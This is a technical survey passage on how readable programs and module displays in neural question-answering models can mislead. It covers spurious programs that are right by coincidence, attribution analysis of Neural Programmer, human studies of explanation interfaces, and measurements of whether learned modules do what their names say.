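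This also shows a limit that testing on longer lists would not reveal. If the copy had to begin at cell 4, overlapping the list, r2 would hold 3, MIN would stop r4 at cell 3, and the model would never reach the last two elements. So the program handles lists of any length but fails for some destinations. The training examples did not require it to handle those destinations, because in all of them the copy began right after the list.

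Some programs use more than one circuit. On the Swap task, the trained model uses one circuit on even steps and another on odd steps. The drawings also leave out what determines when the model stops. At each step the controller outputs a probability of stopping, and if it stopped Copy before step 2n, the result would be incomplete even though the circuit was correct.

### Trees of phrases

The trees in Gupta and Lewis link each value to the words that produced it, which a circuit or a list of steps does not do. In their drawing of "not cylindrical", the word "cylindrical" is paired with the set of all cylinders, and the phrase above it is paired with the set of everything else. Each node also has a type, such as a set of objects, a relation between objects, or a truth value. A reader who suspects a mistake can look for the smallest phrase with the wrong set.

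This works less well for words like "not" and "or". The model represents them as vectors that control a module, and the drawing shows only their type. To find out whether the model treats "or" as a union, a reader has to compare the sets below the node with the set above it, and one example may not be enough. If every large object in the scene is green, "large or green" gives the same set as "green" alone.

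The sets also look more definite than they are. The model stores a number between 0 and 1 for every object, so a drawing that includes everything above one half would treat an object at 0.55 and one at 0.99 alike. These numbers are averages over all trees, not just the printed one. Within any one tree, however, the value of a phrase depends only on the words inside it, although neighboring words affect which tree gets the highest score.

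### Highlighted images

When an intermediate value is a region of a picture, a display can show it by brightening that region. In *Explainable Neural Computation via Stack Neural Module Networks*, Hu, Andreas and colleagues (2018) built a model whose modules pass maps of image regions to one another. For "how many objects are right of the blue object?", a suitable program would find the blue object, shift attention to the right of it, and answer "how many" from the new region. At each step, the display shows the module with the highest weight, the words the step mainly draws on, and the map it produces.

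In *Inferring and Executing Programs for Visual Reasoning*, Johnson, Hariharan and colleagues (2017) print images that look much the same but come from a different calculation. Their modules pass large arrays of numbers that no one can read directly, so they calculate how strongly the answer scores would respond to a small change at each position in the final array, and highlight the positions with the strongest response. To show the effect of adding a module, they ask a series of related questions, such as one about the "blue thing" and then one about the "red thing right of the blue thing". Each picture comes from the end of a complete run of a different program, so the row of pictures doesn't show the intermediate values of any single run, even though it looks like the steps of one program.

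Johnson and colleagues conclude from these pictures that the modules do what their names suggest, partly because exchanging "left" for "right" moves the highlighting and changes the answer. This shows that the exchanged module affects the answer and that the program as a whole responds sensibly, but one would have to examine an individual module's output to learn whether, for example, the module for "blue" finds the blue objects.

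Printed programs can expose mistakes even without pictures. One person asked for the size of the rightmost of two items that share a color, a material and a shape. The program counted the cubes made of the same material as a cylinder and returned 0. A reader can see, without looking at the image, that counting cubes will never produce a size. Another question called for comparing the number of matte blocks with the number of red rubber spheres to the left of a large red cylinder, but the program counted the large red cylinders instead of the spheres. Both mistakes are visible because they are in the program itself. The printout would not show an error made by a module while running a correct program, such as mistaking a cube for a sphere.

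The printed trees can also conceal repairs to malformed programs. The model writes a program as a sequence of functions, and some sequences do not form a complete tree. Johnson and colleagues make these programs runnable by giving the whole image to any function that lacks an input and discarding any leftover functions.

### Information that bypasses the arrows

In the Copy circuit, the drawing shows every input to an operation. ADD returns the sum of two numbers, and nothing else in the model can change the result. Modules often also use information that the drawing doesn't show. In Hu and colleagues' model, most modules that receive a map also receive image features and a summary of the question, neither of which appears as an arrow.

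The summary is a weighted average of vectors, one for each word, and the display highlights the words with the most weight. But the network that produces these vectors reads the whole question in both directions, so the vector for "blue" can contain information about the words around it. If the display highlights "blue", the module may still be using "how many" or "right of". Similarly, the image features at one position also reflect what lies around it, so a bright patch on the blue object doesn't prove that the next module receives information only about that object.

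The final answer can also include contributions that don't pass through the last arrow. Two of the nine modules produce answers, and the model adds up their weighted scores from every step. An early step could therefore contribute to the answer while the graph shows it doing something else.

In this model, the modules left out of the display get little weight. When trained without correct programs, the model put over 98% of the weight on one module at a typical step. When trained with them, it put over 99.99% on one module. When Hu and colleagues ran only the top module at each step, accuracy fell by less than four percentage points, to 90.0% and 94.8% respectively. The omitted modules therefore make a small difference overall, although some answers do depend on them. This test cannot rule out a contribution from the text and image features, which the display also omits, because the top module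 still receives them.

Printing the probability beside each node, and perhaps the runner-up, would be easy and would let readers tell a near tie from a confident choice, but the standard displays of all these models omit both. Drawing the inputs that the graphs leave out would be just as easy but less helpful. An arrow from the whole question to every module would be accurate, but it would show almost nothing about which parts of the question the module used.

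### What people gain from the display

Hu and colleagues noticed that researchers often called such models interpretable without testing whether people could interpret them. They recruited people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and compared three models. Two were versions of their own model, one trained with correct programs and one without. The third, MAC, also works in steps and highlights words and regions, but it uses the same general-purpose unit at every step and has no named modules.

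In the first test, people saw 200 examples from each model, including the model's answer, and rated how clearly they understood the steps. In the second, they saw 100 cases where the model was right and 100 where it was wrong, with the answer hidden, and had to judge whether the model was right in each case. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Model | Clarity (1 to 4) | Right or wrong? | Model's own accuracy |
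|---|---|---|---|
| Named modules, trained with correct programs | 3.47 | 54.5% ± 6.9 | 96.5% |
| Named modules, trained without them | 3.33 | 62.5% ± 6.7 | 93.0% |
| MAC, no named modules | 2.46 | 56.5% ± 6.9 | 98.9% |

People clearly preferred the displays with named modules. But they were worst at spotting failures in the version they found clearest, where their score was within the margin of error of guessing. Hu and colleagues suspect that this version learned to imitate the programs in its training data while solving the problem some other way. If so, its display would look sensible whether or not the model was about to fail.

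That explanation is plausible, but the sample is small. The margins of error are consistent with 200 judgments per model, so the difference between 62.5% and 54.5% is 16 judgments. A difference that large would appear about one time in ten even if both versions were equally easy to judge. The safer conclusion is that much greater clarity did not measurably improve the spotting of failures.

Even 62.5% would be of limited use in practice, where most answers are right. At 93% accuracy, 70 of 1,000 answers are wrong. If people judged right and wrong answers equally well, they would flag as wrong about 44 of those 70 and about 349 of the 930 right ones, so only about one in nine flagged answers would be wrong.

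More recent studies mostly concern language models. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), 125 people each judged ten worked solutions to school math problems, shown in one of four formats, and pointed out the faulty step if there was one. The solutions came from a collection in which most contained a planted error, such as a wrong operator or a missing step.

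| Format | Errors detected | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 64.7 |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 60 |
| Interactive program | 82.5% | 60 |
| Interactive graph | 85.6% | 57.9 |

The graph did best, 12 points above plain text, and people were also fastest with it. Interactive text, which had colored numbers, a summary of the problem and buttons for moving between steps, but no graph, achieved over half of that gain. The remaining five points might be due to the graph itself or, with only about 30 people per format, to chance.

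These results look much better than those of Hu and colleagues, and the type of error probably explains a good part of the difference. Zhou and colleagues planted errors in the steps people read, so anyone who checked each step carefully could find them. In an image model, the error may lie inside a module or in information that never appears on the display. The graph in the math study also only redraws written reasoning, so it is no more reliable than the text as evidence of how the language model reached its answer.

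*Interpretable LLM-based Table Question Answering* (Nguyen, Brugere and colleagues, 2024) describes a system closer to Neural Programmer. A language model writes a plan in which each step uses at most one condition and one column, and then turns each step into a database command. The display shows the table at every step, with the rows and columns in use highlighted in yellow and the cells that meet the condition in green. People and language models tried to predict the system's answer from the display or judge whether the answer was right, and they usually did better with this display than with those of competing methods. Predicting the answer is easier because a reader who can follow the tables can often carry out the last step, whereas judging it requires noticing when a step does not fit the question.

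Nguyen and colleagues also found that people and language models agreed on up to 90.59% of the predictions. They suggest replacing human judges with language models, which would make such studies much cheaper. But a language model can read a long list of commands without getting tired or confused by the layout, so it may be a poor substitute when a study tests whether people can follow a display.

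Some people find graphs confusing. In *Interactive Program Synthesis for Modeling Collaborative Physical Activities from Narrated Demonstrations* (2025), a system inferred a program from people's demonstrations and displayed it as a flow of decisions that they could correct. Of the 20 participants, 16 found it easy to understand and debug. The other four had difficulty, and one said it was confusing at first to tell the arrows from the nodes.

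Participants in studies of programming assistants were similarly enthusiastic about diagrams, but there is less evidence that the diagrams improved results. In *XAI for Coding Agent Failures* (2026), 18 of 20 participants volunteered that diagrams of what an AI coding agent had done were extremely helpful or essential for understanding complex failures. *Vibe-GUIDE* (2026) also measured performance, with 16 participants overseeing an AI system that wrote code, either through chat alone or through chat and a graph of the project. The graph group understood the relationships between parts of the project better and kept a steadier pace, but the median score for the features they built was 6.0 out of 16, against 5.5 for the chat group. The study was too small to rule out a large benefit or a large harm. Participants used the graph mainly to inspect the project's structure and changes, and used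 other tools for verification. They also trusted the system less than the chat group did, which is an improvement only if the chat group trusted it too much.

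## Correct answers from wrong programs

If a question asks for a size and the program counts cubes, the wrong answer will eventually lead someone to look for the fault, but a spurious program gives the right answer, so nobody has a reason to check it.

The program "take the first row, print nation" returns Norland only because the medal table happens to be sorted from most gold medals to fewest. If someone sorts it alphabetically, the program returns Estavia.

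A program can return the correct answer by coincidence even when it computes something unrelated to the question. Lee, Kim and Jung (2023), in *Weakly Supervised Semantic Parsing with Execution-based Spurious Program Filtering*, show a real medal table and the question "How many nations won more than ten silver medals?" The answer is 5. A program that finds Japan's row and prints its rank also returns 5.

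### Why training rewards both programs

Training on answers alone rewards both the gold program and the first-row program, but how much each one gains depends on how probable it already was. Suppose the model has one score per program and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. A training step then moves each score in proportion to

p(program | question, answer) − p(program | question)

The first term is the program's share of the probability once the programs with wrong answers are out of the running. With the probabilities from the earlier example, the steps are:

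| Program | Probability | Share among programs that return Norland | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest gold | 0.6 | 0.86 | +0.26 |
| First row | 0.1 | 0.14 | +0.04 |
| Largest silver | 0.3 | 0 | −0.30 |

Training raises the probability of both successful programs in proportion to their starting probabilities. If those starting probabilities were reversed, with the first-row shortcut at 0.6 and the gold program at 0.1, training on this question would raise the shortcut's probability six times as much as the gold program's.

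Shortcut programs may well begin training with a higher probability than correct ones. In Neural Programmer, the operation "first" needs no column, while argmax needs the correct one. If all 15 operations and all three columns are equally likely at the start, "first" has a probability of 1/15 and argmax on the correct column has a probability of 1/45.

Guu and colleagues tried to reduce this advantage by raising the shares to a power below 1, which makes them more equal. With a power of 0.5, the shares of 0.86 and 0.14 become 0.71 and 0.29. This helps the program with the smaller share, which is the spurious one in the table above. Goldman and colleagues adopted the method and found it improved their results slightly.

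*Compositional Semantic Parsing on Semi-Structured Tables* (2015) warned that allowing longer programs produces more nonsensical ones that still return the right answer, but suggested that a system might learn to avoid them as it saw more examples. That can work only if some of the examples use tables on which the nonsensical programs give wrong answers. If nearly every medal table in the training data lists the winner first, a program that finds the winner by taking the first row will almost never be wrong.

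### A faithful graph of a bad procedure

This is more or less what happened to Neural Programmer. Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues (2018), in *Did the Model Understand the Question?*, trained a copy and looked at its program for "which nation earned the most gold medals?" The program was reset, previous, first, print. On the invented medal table it would run like this:

```
all rows → previous → (1, 1, 0) → first → (1, 0, 0) → print nation → "Norland"
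```

Previous moves every row's mark up by one place. When all rows are selected, the only effect is to drop the last row.

The graph is faithful because, with hard selection, the operations it shows are the ones that produce the answer. But the program is a bad way to find the most gold medals, since no operation uses the gold column. Reading the program is most useful in cases like this, where neither the correct answer nor an accuracy figure that counts it as a success reveals the problem.

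The odd use of "previous" makes some sense because, as Mudrakarta and colleagues point out, medal tables often end with a row of totals. Adding such a row to the invented table, with a gold value of 17, would make "largest gold, print nation" return "Total". Dropping the last row first would fix that, but it would also remove a real nation from any table without totals, giving a wrong answer whenever that nation had won the most gold. So whether a program counts as correct depends partly on which tables it is supposed to handle.

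The same is true of two programs that Neelakantan and colleagues single out as unreliable. For "what team is listed previous to belgium?", the model ran select, previous, first, print. For "who was the next appointed director after lee p. brown?", it ran select, next, last, print. Both work as long as select finds a single entry. If Belgium appeared in two rows, previous would mark two teams, and first would keep the upper one whether or not the person meant that one. This fault is milder than the medal program's, and a human programmer who assumed that names are unique might make the same mistake.

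Programs that combine `select` with an operation such as `first`, `next` or `argmax`, and then apply `print`, produced 27.1% of the model's correct answers on the development questions. Neelakantan and colleagues did not count how many of these programs would fail on other tables.

### Tables that tell programs apart

In *Inferring Logical Forms From Denotations*, Pasupat and Liang (2016) worked out how many programs return the right answer to a typical question. One example pairs a table of an athlete's races with the question "Where did the last 1st place finish occur?" The correct answer is Thailand, in 2007. One spurious program picks the first-place finish with the longest time, which is also the one in Thailand because that race was a relay. Another subtracts 1 from the year in the last row, 2008, and returns the venue for 2007.

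To find all such programs, they grouped partial programs by result. Two partial programs that select the same row are interchangeable from then on, so the search has to explore each distinct result only once. Across 14,152 questions, they found an average of about 25,000 programs per question that gave the right answer. The correct procedure could be written in an average of about 3,000 equivalent forms. The two averages may not cover the same questions, but they suggest that around seven in eight of the programs that would earn a reward are spurious.

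Pasupat and Liang then built invented tables on which these programs would give different answers. They redrew the cells of each column at random from that column's own values, but kept any sorted column sorted. For the medal table, one result could be:

| Nation | Gold | Silver |
|---|---|---|
| Quill | 9 | 8 |
| Norland | 6 | 4 |
| Estavia | 2 | 5 |

Each program below gives the right answer on the original table:

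| Question | Program | Original table | Invented table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who won the most silver? | largest silver | Estavia | Quill |
| Who won the most silver? | second row | Estavia | Norland |
| Who won the most silver? | first name alphabetically | Estavia | Estavia |
| Who won the most gold? | largest gold | Norland | Quill |
| Who won the most gold? | first row | Norland | Quill |

A person who reads the invented table and answers "Quill" to the silver question rules out both spurious programs. No table made this way would expose the first-row program for the gold question, because the gold column was sorted to begin with and stays sorted, so the first row always has the most gold.

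People have to supply the answers for the invented tables, which costs money, so Pasupat and Liang generated 30 per question and chose the five that would be most informative. They first put programs that agreed on all 30 tables into one group, which gave 1,237 groups per question on average. If every group is equally likely to be the correct one, the uncertainty that remains after people answer is

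(1 / N) × sum over sets of n × log₂ n

where N is the number of groups and n is the number of groups in each set that the chosen tables fail to separate. With eight groups, a table that splits them four and four leaves 2 bits of uncertainty. A table that splits them into four pairs leaves 1 bit.

With perfect answers for the five tables, this removed 98.3% of the spurious programs. Answers from crowd workers eliminated the correct programs in 9% of cases, either because the workers made mistakes or because the invented table made no sense, for example by giving someone a date of death before their date of birth. The workers' answers left no programs in 11.3% of cases and removed 92.1% of the spurious programs in the remaining cases. Allowing a program's answer to differ from the workers' on one table cut the share of cases with no programs left to 3%, but also cut the share of spurious programs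 removed to 78%.

Mudrakarta and colleagues used tables of this kind to test Neural Programmer without retraining it. Accuracy on the development questions fell from 33.5% to 23%, a loss of nearly a third of the right answers, which they attribute to the model's reliance on row order.

The drop from 33.5% to 23% could understate or overstate the problem. Sorted columns stayed sorted, so the model could still answer gold-medal questions correctly with "first", and the 23% probably includes some lucky answers. But even a perfect model would lose some accuracy on tables that contain nonsense or have wrong answers attached. The drop does show that a fair part of the original 33.5% depended on how the tables happened to look.

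### Making coincidences rarer

Altered tables can also improve training. Mudrakarta and colleagues mention a 2017 model that gained 7% in accuracy by using them. Other remedies try to get more evidence from existing data.

Goldman and colleagues worked on sentences that are either true or false of a picture, such as "There is a small yellow item not touching any wall". The dataset pairs each sentence with four pictures, so they rewarded a program only if it was right about all four. This cuts the chance that a program that guesses would be rewarded from 1/2 to 1/16.

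| | Accuracy | All four pictures right |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for all four pictures | 85.7% | 67.4% |
| Reward for each picture separately | 58.2% | 11.2% |

Always answering "true" would be right 55.3% of the time, so the model with separate rewards learned very little. If each of its answers had an independent 58.2% chance of being right, it would get all four right 11.5% of the time, which is almost exactly its actual rate.

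The four pictures were not enough. A model trained from scratch with this reward did no better than always answering "true". Goldman and colleagues also had to pool evidence across sentences. They replaced words like "yellow" and "blue" with a general label for colors, so that many sentences shared one pattern, and kept a record of how often each program pattern succeeded. A program that is right by luck for one sentence tends to fail for others with the same pattern. Without this record, the share of sentences with all four pictures right fell from 67.4% to 56.1%.

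*Enforcing Consistency in Weakly Supervised Semantic Parsing* (Gupta, Singh and Gardner, 2021) uses overlap between sentences more directly. "There is a yellow object above a black object" and "There are 2 boxes with a yellow object above a black object" share a phrase, and a correct model should translate it the same way both times. The model puts weights on the words of the sentence as it writes each part of the program. If more than 60% of the weight falls on the shared phrase, that part counts as the phrase's translation. A program gets an extra reward when its translation of the phrase overlaps with the one in the related sentence's program.

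They first had to fix the programming language. Its special-purpose functions kept programs short, but the same phrase had to be translated into different code depending on the rest of the sentence. Most of the gain on the public test set came from the new language, which alone raised the share of sentences with all four pictures right from 61.3% to 69.6%. The extra reward added 1.4 points. On a hidden test set, the two changes together raised the share from 64.3% to 74.0%. The reward only encourages consistency, so it doesn't penalize a model that always translates "above" as "below".

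For each sentence, Lee and colleagues collected the programs that gave the right answers and ran them all on about 80 other pictures. They recorded the most common result for each picture and dropped any program that agreed with fewer than 80% of these results.

A vote among programs can select the correct ones even when most are wrong, because wrong programs are wrong in different ways. By Pasupat and Liang's averages, 25,000 programs fall into 1,237 groups, or about 20 per group, while the correct group has about 3,000.

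The results were modest. In the better of two versions, the vote raised the share of picture sentences with all four right from 74.0% to 75.2%. On WikiTableQuestions, test accuracy rose from 44.5% to 44.8% while development accuracy fell from 43.7% to 43.2%, a change that is hard to distinguish from no effect. Lee and colleagues also found that Gupta and colleagues' consistency reward no longer helped once the model searched more programs.

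To check the vote, the researchers labeled the programs for 30 sentences by hand. Of the programs the vote removed, 99.5% were spurious, but it removed only 40% of all the spurious programs. Requiring agreement on every picture removed 82% of them, yet training with this stricter rule gave worse results, perhaps because it discarded too many programs early on.

For "There are 2 black blocks", the vote favored "at least 2", which Lee and colleagues count as a mistake because they take the sentence to mean exactly 2. Goldman and colleagues, working on the same dataset, list the "exactly 2" reading of "there are 2" among their model's errors because they take the phrase to mean "at least 2". The two teams would therefore label the same program differently. Even the program "there is an object in a box" got a perfect score in this vote, so the pictures chosen for it evidently couldn't distinguish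 some very different procedures.

### Queries that pass by luck

The same problem has recurred in tests of language models that write database queries. These models learn from code, but researchers usually grade them by running the query and comparing its result with a reference query's. *Agent-Agnostic Evaluation of SQL Accuracy in Production Text-to-SQL Systems* (2026) calls this the dominant method and warns that two queries can return the same result while meaning different things. *Taming SQL Complexity* (2025) says such matches are easy to get when the test database is sparse, because many wrong queries return nothing and the right one may too.

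*The Stochastic Shift* (2026) describes a query that should have removed duplicates but didn't. It passed because the database had no duplicates at the time. A language model then generated test data that included some. This method caught all the flawed queries in the study, but it also rejected about 32% of the correct ones. Ten years earlier, Pasupat and Liang's crowd workers also rejected correct programs, though less often.

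*SpotIt* (2025) uses a formal verification tool to search for a database on which the generated query and the reference query return different results. In one case, the tool produced a table with two rows for the same patient, whom the generated query counted twice and the reference counted once. In another, the generated query was fine, but the reference contained a badly written condition. A test that treats the reference as correct will count the mismatch as the model's error.

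These checks all need a reference or a correct answer, and someone using a system to learn the answer has neither. *PropTest* (2024) instead has a language model write tests for properties that a visual program's result should have. Running the tests improved accuracy by only 0.8 points on one set of questions about images, and a wrong result still passes if it has the expected properties.

Written reasoning can also be wrong when the answer is right, especially if there are few answers to choose from. *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways* (2025) examined outputs with an error in the reasoning, the final choice or both. On one kind of true-or-false question, about 96% of the flawed outputs from the model Gemma combined wrong reasoning with the right choice. Sometimes the model gave its answer before it wrote any reasoning. *Mitigating Spurious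 Correlations Between Question and Answer via Chain-of-Thought Correctness Perception Distillation* (2025) describes small models that were trained to imitate written reasoning and wrote steps with no causal relation to their answers. For a reader, such steps are worse than a spurious program, because the program did produce the answer, and fixing it would fix the model's behavior on other tables.

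### Why the model chose this program

Reading reset, previous, first, print shows that the model ignored the gold column, but not why it scored these operations so highly.

Mudrakarta and colleagues investigated the scoring with integrated gradients, a method that divides a change in a model's output among its inputs. It compares the real question with a baseline, here an empty question about the same table. The method moves gradually from the baseline to the real question and adds up how strongly the output responds to each word along the way:

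attribution of input i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

F is the probability of a choice, such as "first" at step 3. The vector x stands for the question, x′ for the baseline, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the question. As a simple example, suppose F is x₁ × x₂ and both inputs go from 0 to 1. The derivative of F with respect to x₁ is x₂, which equals α along the path, and the integral of α from 0 to 1 is ½. Each input gets an attribution of ½, and the two add up to 1, the total change in F. The attributions always add up to the total change.

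For the choice of "first" in the gold-medal question, Mudrakarta and colleagues report these values:

| Input | Attribution |
|---|---|
| Scores for columns that match the question | +1.96 |
| "gold" | +0.98 |
| "most" | −0.62 |
| "nation" | −0.42 |
| "earned" | −0.28 |
| "medals" | −0.23 |
| "which" | −0.21 |
| Marker for a column match | −0.10 |
| "the" | −0.09 |

They add up to 0.99, so the question raised the probability of "first" from almost zero to almost one. With an empty question, the model would have chosen the largest value at this step. The word "most" correctly lowered the probability of "first", but "gold" and the matching column raised it by more. This is probably because medal tables in the training data usually list the winner first, so the top row was usually right when a question mentioned gold.

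The method explains a choice only relative to the baseline, so it assigns nothing to the words when the empty question leads to the same choice. The points along the path from the baseline to the question are also blends of the two, which the model never receives in use. Mudrakarta and colleagues therefore tested the attributions by changing the questions.

The model's choice of operations often depended on words with little meaning. In "what ethnicity is at the top?", the word "at" led the model to choose the operation "next". Without "at", it chose a different operation and got the answer wrong. Deleting words like "at", "the" and "a" lowered accuracy from 33.5% to 28.5%. The model kept more than half its accuracy when it was given only the column scores, a marker for table matches, and the words "many", "number", "after" and "total".

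They then wrote empty phrases that contained trigger words and attached them to the questions. For comparison, they used phrases without trigger words.

| Phrase | Accuracy at the start of the question | Accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|
| "in not a lot of words" | 20.6% | 10.0% |
| "if its all the same" | 21.8% | 18.7% |
| "in not many words" | 15.6% | 11.2% |
| "one way or another" | 23.5% | 20.0% |
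| "please answer" (no triggers) | 32.3% | 30.7% |
| "do you know" (no triggers) | 31.2% | 29.5% |

Accuracy fell from 33.5% to 3.3% when a question counted as correct only if the model answered it correctly with each of the first four phrases. The most harmful single phrase lowered accuracy to 10.0%. The two phrases without triggers, combined in the same way, lowered it to 27.1%. This comparison is a little uneven because four phrases have more chances to cause an error than two, but the attributions clearly identified which words would do harm.

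Some of the model's choices had little to do with the question. When Mudrakarta and colleagues gave it empty questions, it still produced programs, and two sequences of operations covered 177 of the 320 tables they list. One of these sequences was reset, previous, max, print, which went with column names like "rank", "gold" and "nation". The model therefore tended to drop the last row of a medal table even without a question. Since these choices depended on the column names and not the entries, the model couldn't check whether the last row was a total.

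On real questions, 36.9% of the operations matched those produced from the table alone. This figure overstates the problem, because almost all the default programs end in print, and so do about 69% of the programs behind the model's correct answers. Matches on the last of the four steps could therefore account for about 17 of the 37 percentage points without any error by the model.

Mudrakarta and colleagues found similar weaknesses in a network that answers questions about photographs directly, without a readable program. It correctly answered "very" when asked how symmetrical some white bricks were, but gave the same answer when asked how spherical they were. It kept 44.3% of its accuracy when given no question, and over half when every word except "color" was deleted. Three empty phrases together reduced its accuracy from 61.1% to 19%.

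A test on a third model, which answers questions about passages of text, used attributions to predict which misleading sentences would fail to fool it. A sentence was expected to fail if it left out a noun or adjective that the model relied on. Such sentences failed 63% of the time, and the others 40%. The attributions were therefore informative about the model's behavior, but far from sufficient to predict individual cases.

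### How far a 2016 model is a guide

These details are specific to Neural Programmer. It was trained on about 10,000 questions, which gave it little opportunity to learn that "at" is usually unimportant, and a copy trained from different starting values might have picked up different trigger words. Language models are trained on vastly more text, including plenty of empty phrases, so Neural Programmer's drop to 3.3% accuracy doesn't show how well they would handle such phrases.

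A model trained on answers gets the same reward for any two programs that give the same answers on all of its training data. Using more varied data makes such pairs rarer, but increasing the size of the network does not.

Current language models are also sensitive to row order, as Neural Programmer was. Dong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Power of Order*, reordered the rows and columns of tables in ways that should not affect the answer, and found that random shuffling alone sometimes made these models answer wrongly. They also searched for the most damaging order. A table with eight rows of data and eight columns has about 1.6 billion arrangements, too many to try, so they let the search blend arrangements and follow the gradient, much as soft selection blends operations. A penalty on entropy kept the blend close to a single arrangement, and the search ended by rounding to the nearest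 real one. The resulting tables lowered the performance of a wide range of models, and an arrangement that harmed one model often harmed others. *Understanding Errors in LLM-Based Question Answering over Imperfect Tables* (2026) also uses reordering, to test whether a system's ability to find faulty entries depends on where they are.

The cause is probably different, however. Neural Programmer went wrong because it selected "first". Dong and colleagues attribute the problem in language models to their reading a table as one long sequence of text, in which position always matters. If shuffling the table changes a model's answer, the model depends on the order, but it may not be following anything like a first-row procedure.

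## Operations that do not do what their names say

The spurious programs for the medal table misused operations, but those operations were fixed code and did exactly what their names suggest. A module may not do what its name suggests, because its designers choose only the name and the form of its inputs and outputs, and training determines the rest. A model can therefore run the correct program while its steps do something the reader doesn't expect.

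### From "find[dogs]" to the dogs

A reader who sees the step find[dogs] and concludes that the model located the dogs is relying on three claims:

- The model ran a step called find[dogs].
- A step called find[dogs] marks the regions of the image that contain dogs.
- The later steps used those marks to reach the answer.

With hard selection, the model certainly ran the selected step. The step's output is also certain if the operation is fixed code, but someone has to check the output of a learned module, because training on answers alone rewards modules only for their combined output.

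Take the program count(filter[black](find[dogs])) and an invented picture with three regions: a black dog, a white dog and a black cat. In the image model that Subramanian and colleagues studied, find gives each region a number between 0 and 1, and filter multiplies that number by a score of its own. At least four ways of dividing the work give the right count:

| Division of the work | find[dogs] | Scores from filter[black] | After filter | Count |
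|---|---|---|---|---|
| As the names suggest | (1, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 0) | 1 |
| Find does everything | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 0, 0) | 1 |
| Filter does everything | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | 1 |
| The two swap jobs | (1, 0, 1) | (1, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | 1 |

Other sentences rule out some of these possibilities. "There are two dogs" needs no filter, so a find module that always returned only black dogs would get it wrong. But if the module can use the word "black" from elsewhere in the sentence, it could return only the black dogs when that word appears and all the dogs when it doesn't, and both answers would be right.

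The program for "All the dogs are black" compares the number of dogs with the number of black dogs. One model correctly answered "false" even though its find module had missed a dog. Subramanian and colleagues attribute this to find also doing the filter module's job. That can't be the whole explanation, because if find returned only black dogs, the two counts would be equal and the answer would be "true". At least one later module must have compensated for the missing dog.

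### Checking modules one at a time

Earlier work had mostly judged modules by looking at a few examples. Subramanian and colleagues measured module-wise faithfulness, or how closely each module's output matches what people expect from an operation of that name.

Their image model decides whether a sentence is true of a pair of photographs. At most five of its operations have learned parts: find, filter, count, relocate (which moves, for example, from a dog to its tongue) and with-relation (which keeps objects that stand in some relation to others). The rest, such as "equal" and "and", are fixed formulas. For 536 examples, experts drew boxes around the regions that each find, filter, relocate and with-relation step should return. The researchers also gave the model the correct program and the words each module should use, so it could not fail by choosing the wrong program.

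An object detector proposes 36 regions per image, and a module marks a region by giving it a probability above 0.5. A marked region is right if it overlaps a hand-drawn box closely enough, meaning that the area they share is more than half of the area they cover together. Precision is the share of marked regions that are right, and recall is the share of hand-drawn boxes that the module found. The F1 score combines them:

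F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The detector sometimes proposes no suitable region, so even perfect modules would average only 0.89.

| Image model | Accuracy | F1, all modules | F1, find | F1, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No program | 71.7% | – | – | – |
| Flexible count | 71.2% | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| Count by adding probabilities | 68.4% | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Count by merging regions | 69.6% | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
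| Merging, isolated words | 67.3% | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| Merging, pretrained modules | 69.6% | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| Merging, both remedies | 68.7% | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.41 |

The model with the flexible count module was almost as accurate as a network with no program, but its modules rarely did what their names say. The best variant was much more faithful but 2.5 points less accurate.

These scores average over examples, and other ways of averaging change the size of the gap. When Subramanian and colleagues pooled all the marked regions, about 7% of the flexible model's were right, compared with 34% of the best model's. Averaging over individual uses of a module, with each image counted separately, narrowed the gap to 0.39 for the flexible model against 0.55 for the best. Some of the wrong regions were near misses. Counting a region as wrong only if it touched no correct box raised the best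 model's score, averaged over examples, from 0.47 to 0.62. The flexible model came last and the best variant first under every method.

A module's reliability also depends on the word it receives. Find[dogs] scored 0.71 on average, but the same module scored 0.29 for barbells, 0.22 for rolls of toilet paper and 0.05 for safety pins. Someone who tested a model only on pictures of dogs would trust its "find" step far too much.

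The text model answers questions about passages, many of them sports reports, that require counting or comparing numbers. Each module spreads a total probability of 1 over the words of the passage. For 215 questions, the researchers marked the stretches of text that each module should select, and calculated an error:

error = − sum over marked stretches of log(probability the module gives to that stretch)

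Suppose a passage mentions three touchdowns. A find[touchdown] module that gives each a third of the probability has an error of 3.3, using natural logarithms. One that gives 0.98 to the longest touchdown and 0.01 to each of the others has an error of 9.2. The lowest possible error therefore rises with the number of stretches, so the averages below can rank models but don't measure how close they are to perfect.

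| Text model | Answer score (F1) | Module error |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with some programs | 65.3 | 11.2 |
| The same, with module outputs supervised | 65.7 | 6.5 |
| Trained with some programs, no sorting or comparison | 63.8 | 8.4 |
| Trained without programs, with a bypass module | 63.5 | 9.5 |
| Trained without programs, no bypass module | 60.8 | 6.9 |

### Why the meanings drift

In the image model, every program contains a `count` module near the end. The flexible version averages the regions' visual features, weighted by the probabilities from earlier modules, and runs the result through small networks. Because it receives visual features, it can learn to recognize black dogs without relying on `find`. In one example, it correctly counted three objects even though the probabilities from `find` were meaningless. When the model gives a wrong answer, training can correct it by changing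 `count` and leaving `find` as it is.

The remedy is a count module that does not receive the image as input. The simplest version adds up the probabilities, so training on a wrong answer directly adjusts the modules below it. This raised faithfulness from 0.11 to 0.28 but lowered accuracy by 2.8 points. Simple addition counts overlapping regions twice, and it counts twenty regions with a probability of 5% each as one dog. A version with fewer than 300 learned numbers merges overlapping regions and ignores unlikely ones. It recovered 1.2 points of accuracy and was equally faithful. But neither version ensures that the find module marks the right regions, because marking the cats in a picture with two dogs and two cats also gives the right number of dogs.

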